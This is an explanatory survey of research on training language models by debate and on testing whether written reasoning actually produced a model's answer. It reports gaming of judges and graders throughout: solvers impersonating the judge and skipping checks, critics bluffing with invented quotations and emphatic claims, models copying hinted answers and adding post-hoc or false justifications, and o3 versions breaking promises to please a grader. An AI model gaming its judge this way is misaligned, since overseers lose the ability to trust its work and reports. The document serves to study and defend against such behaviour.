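Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge limited to fast checks can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking one agent's answer. With perfect players and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, including finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. They call this only an analogy, since neither people nor trained models play perfectly. One solution followed by one critique is also a much shorter game than the theorem requires.

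The argument assumes that the judge gets the last, simplest question right, and that training reaches the honest equilibrium and stays there. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Kenton and colleagues add that both agents must try their hardest to win, because two agents that wanted to fool the judge could let each other's errors pass.

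In Irving and colleagues' experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the agents could reveal only real pixels, while a debater using language can invent evidence.

Early attempts to train language models as debaters used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater an answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that this training made judges more accurate, whereas earlier training had produced no significant improvement. But training a model to defend an assigned answer doesn't teach it to find the right one.

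### Training a solver and a critic together

In the Google DeepMind study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it, as might happen if developers used an older model to train a newer one.

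The policy played both the solver and the critic, and in each role it could reason privately before writing its visible response. To train one turn, the program kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of that turn. It updated the policy only on those versions, so the solver got no credit for what the critic wrote.

The main comparison had three set-ups. Correct answers entered the training only in the last one, which serves as an approximate upper limit.

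| Set-up | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Average of eight verdicts on the solution | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | Average of eight verdicts on the solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Solver with answer key | Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

To measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $p_R$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $p_W$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a fraction $x$ of all the answers is right and the judge accepts a fraction $y$ of them, the coefficient is

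$$(p_R - p_W)\,\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 72 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 77% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.26 because it accepts almost every answer.

With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall than without one, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

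The critic may not fully explain the steadier accuracy, because the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch to train the solver's solutions. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

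### How the solver fooled the judge

The solvers trained with and without a critic also behaved differently, which is harder to explain by a slower learning rate. The solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

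In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever is on top. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed, and the solver must find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would come next. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, and the total over all cases is 704. The solver wrote an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws", called its answer an "easy win", and repeated several times that it would be rewarded, but did not check its assumption. The judge followed the same reasoning and accepted 128.

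With a critic, the solver no longer showed this pattern of hacking late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic could also find real errors. In one case, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in under 100 words that it couldn't, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer.

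### How the critic fooled the judge

The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

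Even then, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques, written in capital letters, that claim a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They think the critic has an advantage because it reads the solution first and can adapt its attack to it, while the solver must write a solution that withstands any attack.

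Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Its reward was $1-r$, so it lost reward by confirming a correct solution.

Whether this matters depends on what developers want from the training. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, much as a lawyer argues a case regardless of guilt, because developers would discard the critic and keep only the solver's first response. On average, a right answer earns $p_R - p_W$ more reward than a wrong one, where $p_R$ and $p_W$ are again the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer. If a bluffing critic lowers $p_R$ from 0.9 to 0.5 and $p_W$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the judge rejects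 half of all right answers, but the difference is still 0.4. An algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward would then give the solver the same expected advantages as before. If bluffing brings both probabilities close to zero, the solver gets almost no training signal, which could explain why accuracy collapsed without word limits.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that fits this account. It used a similar design with a smaller policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse over training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already too good at these problems, which led the experimenters to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Both experiments show that debate can train a better solver,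 but their results differ on whether it keeps the judge reliable. They used different models, problems and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

Bluffing would do more harm in a discussion between agents than it does here, because the critic's messages would be part of the output and other agents would read them. A critic that has learned to attack every solution would pressure agents with right answers to abandon them.

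### Weaker judges and misleading prompts

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

Adding a rebuttal from the solver helped the weakened judge but not the ordinary one. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it saw a solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. Training with this judge and rebuttals produced a solver almost as accurate as the one trained by debate with the ordinary judge. The rebuttals weren't well argued, since the solver answered the critic with capital letters and accusations of its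 own.

In another test, a prompt told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. It complied at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training gradually overrode the prompt, and the solver's peak accuracy came close to that of an ordinary solver, with or without a critic. The researchers think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. Lying was sometimes easier for the critic, though. When its prompt told it to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them.

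Instructing a model to deceive is a mild test, because the reward discouraged deception throughout training. A model that had learned to deceive its judge in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Does the critic need to learn?

The original argument depends on both sides improving. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than training the solver alone. They conclude that the critic must train with the solver.

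The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A judge scored every pair of solution and critique, and the researchers calculated what would happen if the solver or the critic picked its highest-scoring response from a given number of random draws. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the top solution has an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% for a single draw. This imitates training by shifting probability toward responses that win, without changing the model.

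On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the share of solutions that the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct. Adding a critic reduced this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques did not measurably change the solver's accuracy, and a critic that simply followed its prompt was enough on most questions.

Both results may be right. Selection can only choose among responses that the original model writes, so it can't reproduce a habit that takes many updates to develop, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might handle ordinary mistakes well but fail against such a habit. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 questions, and the uncertainty grew as the selection became stricter, so they could have missed a small benefit from better critiques. On formal proofs, adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver think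 longer worked better than debate.

### Whether the judge can use a critique

A good critique helps only if the judge can tell it from a bad one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the solver argued for its own solution without a critic.

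The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution.

| Problems | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
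| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three critic-judge pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked the solution much less often after the critic had given its view, and treated its disagreement as something to summarise rather than a claim to check.

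With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis. The two conditions held or failed together, so the results can't show whether one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (a post they rewrote in June 2026), describe the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. The table shows that this capability can't simply be the share of problems the judge can solve.

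Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection of right ones hardly changed. This is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the policy to repeat it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But these critics hadn't been trained to win and were free to agree. Kenton and colleagues' critics lost their tendency to agree during training, so a good result with an untrained critic doesn't guarantee that the advantage will last once the critic is trained.

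Kenton and colleagues also have evidence that persuading the judge is harder than finding errors. They trained a critic with the answer key on solutions from a fixed solver. The critic learned to say whether an answer was right reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when it was rewarded only if the judge reached the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

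### A verdict on the answer

In all of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, rather than whether the reasoning was sound. This weakens the main theoretical advantage of having a critic. In the prime-counting game, exposing one false claim settles the debate, but here it may not settle whether the final answer is right.

Suppose a solver of the pen problem writes 3 × 5 = 16 and then 16 − 3 = 12. The critic correctly points out that 3 × 5 is 15. The judge can confirm this at once, but its task is to decide whether 12 is right. Since it can no longer trust the solution, it has to solve the problem itself, and if it does so correctly, it will also get 12 and must side with the solver. On a competition problem that the judge can't solve, the critic's true observation does little to help it decide whether the final answer is right.

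A critic in this game must therefore show both that a step is wrong and that the error changes the answer. The second part can take as much work as solving the problem, and the critic has to explain it to a weaker model in at most 150 words. The reward also gives the critic a reason to exaggerate. Many correct answers come with flawed reasoning, and honestly describing such a flaw should earn the critic nothing from a reliable judge, while claiming that it makes the answer wrong might earn something.

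If the judge rules correctly, the solver gets the same reward for a lucky solution as for a sound one. Sound reasoning can still help indirectly, because a judge that struggles with a problem is more likely to accept an explanation it can follow. The one exception is that the judge is told to reject solutions that cite advanced results without proving them. Kenton and colleagues measured only whether final answers were right, so their gains are evidence of better answers, but the effect on reasoning is unknown.

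A judge could instead rule on whether every step is valid. The critic would then need to find only one error, as in the original argument. But the judge would be harder to check, because an answer key immediately shows when a verdict on an answer is wrong, while grading a verdict on reasoning takes an expert or a proof checker. The critic could also win by pointing out trivial omissions unless the rules said how much detail a solution needs. Asking the solver to make its work easier to check isn't enough either. When Kenton and colleagues required short numbered steps in training without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

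### Questions without an answer key

Debate would be most useful on questions whose answers no program can check, but on those questions a judge also has the least to check an argument against. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily rhetoric can sway people in that position. Each of their 369 participants read a debate about a detective story they had not read. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

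In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on information from the opening. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The styles could help whichever side used them, whether it was arguing for the truth or a lie.

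Speaking order had a larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is 52%, barely better than choosing a suspect at random. Participants who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This suggests that instructions to look for such evidence might help, but the physical evidence may instead have been clearer in some stories.

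The researchers kept only manipulated debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the styles may be more effective here than on average. They also instructed the debaters to use these styles. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, however, learned to use length and emphasis without instructions. Together, the studies make it likely that training against human verdicts would teach similar habits, but neither tested this directly.

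In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Hosseini Mohtasham and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a more open-ended task, proposing ideas for scientific research. The model reads a research question drawn from a published paper and proposes a method. Several copies of a larger model then discuss whether the proposal matches the paper's method, as described in its abstract. The smaller model earns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

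The models in this discussion are all judges, and none is rewarded for defeating the solver. There is also a reference answer, but a program can't compare it word for word. The researchers tried panels with different roles and chose two analysts, who break the proposal and the abstract into their main parts, and an evaluator, who decides whether they match. Removing the critic from a larger panel made little difference, but removing the analyst lowered precision, the share of accepted proposals that really match, to 78%.

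The chosen panel had a precision of 100% but accepted only 30% of the proposals that should have matched. A judge this strict is hard to exploit, which matters in training, but it gives no reward for most good proposals or for good ideas that differ from the published one. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble existing work.

Experts rated ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students. The trained model's average ratings were higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), but lower for feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). Each of the trained model's ideas was the best of ten attempts, so selection may account for some of the gain. The researchers compared the accuracy of the panels' verdicts but didn't train a separate model with each panel, so the ratings don't show how much the discussion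 among judges contributed.

### Learning what the judge wants

Even if the judge is always right, we can't tell from its rewards why the solver answers correctly. The solver may have learned to solve the problems or to work out what the judge will reward. The two look the same as long as the judge rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding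 task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the later version's behaviour by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the earlier version. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the later version was more honest. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more clearly in some than in others. In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

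None of these models had been trained by debate, so the results don't show whether debate strengthens or weakens this tendency, and there are reasons to expect either. Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic should help, because a model learns to get around what its developers want each time a trick earns a reward, and a critic reduces the reward for such tricks. But they also tell the solver in its prompt that it has to convince a judge, and a solver that predicts the judge well will win more often. The solution to the letter problem, with its imaginary review and talk of rewards, shows how openly a model can reason about its judge when no critic is present. If a critic led the model to leave out those comments, the model might still be reasoning about its judge without writing it down.

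## Testing whether a stated justification produced the answer

Judges, critics and step scorers all evaluate what an agent wrote. But a written justification may not support the answer, or it may support the answer without having helped to produce it. For an agent whose final answer is 12 in the pen problem, this gives four possibilities.

| | The steps produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
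|---|---|---|
| Steps support the answer | Works out 15 − 3 = 12 and answers 12 | Copies 12 from a peer, then writes 15 − 3 = 12 |
| Steps don't support the answer | Works out 3 × 5 = 16 and 16 − 3 = 12, and answers 12 | Copies 12, then writes 3 × 5 = 16 and 16 − 3 = 12 |

The justifications in the right-hand column are post-hoc, and those in the bottom row are spurious.

A valid post-hoc justification is harmless when a reader only needs to know whether the conclusion is true. Mathematicians often guess a result before proving it, and someone checking the proof doesn't need to know where the guess came from. Likewise, the agent that copied 12 has still given its peers a calculation they can check.

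A justification that didn't produce the answer misleads a reader who uses it to predict what the agent will do. Someone who reads "15 − 3 = 12" would expect the agent to answer 12 whatever its peers had written. If the agent copied 12 from a peer, it may well answer 15 the next time a peer writes 15, and add a calculation to match.

The text alone can't show what produced an answer, as Pan and colleagues point out, so a researcher has to change something and run the model again.

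### Three ways to intervene

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32." If the answer changes to 32, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

When a hint changes a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually does not acknowledge it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested this on the small model Gemma-3-4B with 27 sets of puzzles. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of the cases where it changed the answer, and in only 6.9% when the hint was a user's opinion. Larger models can do just as badly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave gpt-oss-120b problems about whether one statement follows from another.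 A second model read its reasoning and detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

Some of these changes may not be caused by the hint. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed, even with the randomness setting at zero. An explanation can't fairly be expected to mention a hint that didn't affect the answer, so the test needs repeated runs without the hint for comparison. The test also covers only influences that the researcher thought to plant.

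Another test alters the reasoning. Suppose a model wrote "3 × 5 = 15, so 15 − 3 = 12". A program changes the first 15 to 16, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. If the model now answers 13, it was relying on the written figure. If it still answers 12, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, so the test can make a careful reasoner look unfaithful.

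*RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning for a different position and sets two conditions for faithfulness. The reasoning and the answer must agree before and after the insertion, and the insertion must change the position of the reasoning, the answer, or both. Under this definition too, rejecting a bad insertion does not show that a model's reasoning influences its answer.

An answer can also have two sufficient causes. If an agent calculated 12 and also saw a peer's 12, removing either one alone would leave the answer unchanged. A test that removes only the calculation would wrongly suggest that the calculation played no part.

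### Forcing an early answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measured how much of its written reasoning a model needs. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and averages the reward for the answers at each point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning written before the cut.

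The table shows invented results for two solutions that both end in the right answer.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Answer available from the start | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The researchers trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer appeared at the start, disguised as the problem's number. The models learned to copy it and write reasoning that led to it. In one problem about arranging books, the correct answer was 48, and a model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96. In another, the model's reasoning reached a wrong result and then appeared to correct it, but the model could already give the hinted number when forced to answer early.

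To find out which answers were copied, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. They counted a solution as cheating if its TRACE score was above the model's average before training. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every case without false alarms. On mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

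A high score means the model didn't need the reasoning it wrote, and cheating is only one possible explanation. A model that has become better at arithmetic might also answer correctly before writing the steps. The threshold comes from the model before training, so the method could wrongly flag this improvement as cheating.

The problem would be worse in a discussion, where every agent can see its own earlier answer and its peers' answers. Even an agent that carefully rechecks its work could give a correct answer at the first point where its reasoning is cut off. A useful threshold would have to come from agents that can see the same answers.

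### What a reader can find in the text

Interventions are unnecessary when the text itself shows the problem. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited solutions to hard science and mathematics questions for "solution hacking", which means reaching the correct answer but using a shortcut for an essential step that the question was meant to test. Examples include guessing a formula from memory and fitting it to the data, and extending a pattern from a few cases without proof.

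Their detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions. Across frontier models, it flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of answers that had received credit.

In many of these solutions, the model openly describes the shortcut. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer and checking it. Its reasoning may faithfully describe a bad method, in which case a test for hidden influences would not catch the flaw.

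Whether a method is bad can also depend on what the examiner wanted. One of Ren and colleagues' main examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, searched nearby and found six primes with the right product. They call this a hack because the search replaced the intended derivation. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes proves the answer is right. The justification is valid, and it is how the model found the answer.

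When models were told to avoid shortcuts, and to decline to answer if they had no valid derivation, their accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction therefore removed some sound solutions, but more hacks.

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) used one language model to audit another's reasoning. The auditor doesn't have the correct answer and judges only whether the steps support the conclusion. They gave models 500 grade-school problems, each with a confident but wrong hint. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B correctly calculated 20 + 25 = 45 and then wrote, "To align with your suggestion, the total is 50." The auditor pointed out the contradiction without supplying an answer, and the model changed its answer to 45.

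Llama's accuracy on these problems was 96.2% without the hints, 90.2% with them and 96.6% after an audit. Some of the recovery may come from getting a second attempt, since the comparison was with a single unaudited answer.

The auditor's wording could also do harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that property fees exceeded a budget by $9,500, but the hint gave $11,403. A polite version of the auditor praised the calculation and asked whether they had missed a "setup fee". Claude then added an assumed fee to reach $11,403. Chang and Geng present this as the model inventing a justification, but the auditor had suggested the fee. As with the invented critiques in debate training, a message meant to improve reasoning can introduce a falsehood.

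On questions about cause and effect, the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. In 51 cases, no version of the audit helped any model, because the reasoning was consistent throughout but wrong. A consistency check would also pass an agent that copied 12 and wrote a correct calculation, since its steps support its answer.

### Did the peer's argument change the answer?

In a discussion, an agent often gives a reason for changing its mind. Suppose agent B switches from 15 to 12 and writes, "A's point about the three pens convinced me." To test whether it did, a researcher can rerun the discussion from just before B's reply, keeping A's answer of 12 but replacing A's argument. The table shows what might happen over many runs.

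| What B reads from A | B switches, argument mattered | B switches, answer was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12, with the original argument | 90% | 90% |
| 12, with no argument | 25% | 85% |
| 12, with irrelevant text of equal length | 25% | 85% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |

The results in the middle column make B's explanation believable. In the last column, B would nearly always have switched even without A's point. The row with irrelevant text checks whether B responds to length, and the last row shows how often B corrects itself unaided. Even clear results like these describe what B tends to do in this situation and don't prove what happened in the original run.

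B also named a particular point, so the researcher can delete only the three pens from A's message. *Position* (2026) describes a general version of this test. A program identifies the factors the model cited as decisive in its reasoning, builds an altered prompt based on them, and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what its reasoning implied.

Hao and colleagues ran most of the replacement test. They gave each agent a correct answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and then a message from a peer with a wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer the same and changed what came with it. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer.

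| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

For GPT-4o, the bare answer had about three quarters of the effect of the full argument. If a GPT-4o agent in this test had written that the peer's reasoning convinced it, the claim would often have been misleading. Arguments made more difference to the other two models, at least in relative terms. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to adopt an answer accompanied by empty text than one stated alone, perhaps because it detected that the text explained nothing.

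These rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o agents had tended to abandon right answers. The specific reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so its content may not explain all of its extra effect. The experiment compared the agents' answers but did not check them against the reasons the agents gave, so it does not show whether those reasons were faithful.

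A single test of this kind takes many extra runs, so a warning sign that needs less computation would be useful. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model gives to its own words could serve as one. Two GPT-4o-mini agents discussed what score a student's essay deserved. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor challenged its argument. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

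They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen response without a failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The Constructor's confidence scored 0.804, but the Auditor's scored only 0.634. Confidence is therefore a worse guide to failures by the Auditor, whose job is to find fault and whose false criticisms could push other agents away from a right answer.

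Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best. They tested only essay scoring, with one model writing and one judging. They acknowledge that both confidence and the judge's ratings could reflect post-hoc justifications. Qian found that a model's probability for its chosen option roughly doubled once its own answer was in the text. An agent that has already chosen an answer may therefore defend it confidently, whatever its original reasons for choosing it.

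Another approach is to record reasons during the discussion. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that agents keep a structured record of what they currently accept. Each update would list what changed, the evidence for it, where that evidence came from and how reliable the source is. A filter would limit or reject changes that have weak evidence and seem to exploit a known vulnerability, and could stop them from spreading to other agents.

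Manufactured agreement is a particular concern. In an online auction, agents controlled by the seller might bid and comment so that a genuine buyer thinks many people want the item. The buyer learns that several apparently separate participants agree, but nothing new about the item itself. Similarly, if three agents in a discussion all answer 12 but two of them copied the third, their agreement provides little extra evidence that 12 is correct.

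RAudit includes a rough measure of this problem, which treats agreement as suspicious if the agents' answers converge while the evidence they cite overlaps less. But agents that reach the same answer from different evidence may provide stronger support than agents that all cite the same passage. Overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a record of sources would help.

Li and colleagues' paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how well such a system detects bad updates. An agent could fill in the record with post-hoc reasons. The record would still be useful because it commits the agent to a particular piece of evidence, which a researcher can remove before rerunning the turn.

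### Using the tests as rewards

If a test can show that reasoning produced an answer, training could reward models for passing it. Some rewards named for "faithfulness" measure something else. *FaithRL* (2026), for example, uses the word for steps supported by the evidence supplied with a question, which a reader can check without knowing how the model reached its answer.

The Path Faithfulness Reward, introduced by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, compares a solution with a reference. The policy first receives both the question and the correct answer and writes several candidate chains of reasoning. The program keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. It then scores each step of a new solution by how much the solution so far helps the policy to continue the reference:

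$$r_i = \max_t\,\big[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the solution up to step $i$, and $s_t$ is the reference from step $t$ onward. The second term uses a masked version of the solution, so that a step isn't rewarded merely because the rest of the reference was already easy to predict. Suppose an agent writes "3 × 5 = 15" and the best-matching remainder of the reference is "15 − 3 = 12". If that remainder has a probability of 0.6 after the agent's step and 0.2 with the step masked, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. For the last step, the reward is instead the log-probability of the correct answer, and later steps have more weight in the total.

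This measures how close a solution is to the reference, not what caused its answer. The reference is a post-hoc justification, because the policy already had the answer when it wrote the reference. An agent that copied the answer 12 from a peer and added the standard calculation would score well.

Zhong and colleagues use the reward only when every properly formatted solution in a group is wrong, so that the policy can learn from failed attempts. They report better results on reading comprehension and medical questions than with earlier methods. But they never use the reward to compare two right answers, which is the case that needs a test for post-hoc justification. The number of probability calculations grows with the square of the number of steps, so they limit the steps. A ten-step solution takes on the order of 100 calculations, in addition to writing the candidate references.

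Other rewards use the interventions directly, and policies have learned to exploit these rewards. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with a final-answer reward, then added different causal rewards for correct responses. The table shows accuracy on five new kinds of puzzle and how often the model acknowledged a hint that changed its answer.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged |
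|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Final answer only | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Plus: cutting reasoning short changes the answer | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Plus: cutting reasoning short makes the answer less probable | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Plus: inserted errors change the answer | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Plus: shuffling the steps makes the answer less probable | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The two rewards based on cutting the reasoning short made the reasoning much less informative. Its average length fell from 1,890 tokens with the final-answer reward to 350 and 316 with these two, and only 27% and 30% of the reasoning explicitly derived the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that when the reasoning contains little useful information, the answer is closer to a guess and changes easily wherever the program cuts the text.

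Rewarding sensitivity to inserted errors had a different side effect. The share of responses with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", fell from 18% to 12%. When a program inserts a mistake into the reasoning, a model that corrects the mistake keeps its answer and so loses reward. In a discussion, this reward would discourage the checking that agents need to catch one another's errors.

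CRoS, the method in the last row, keeps every step but changes the order. A program splits the reasoning at line breaks and shuffles it twice. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, first with the original order and then with each shuffled one. The score is the drop:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{\ell(\tilde s_1) + \ell(\tilde s_2)}{2}$$

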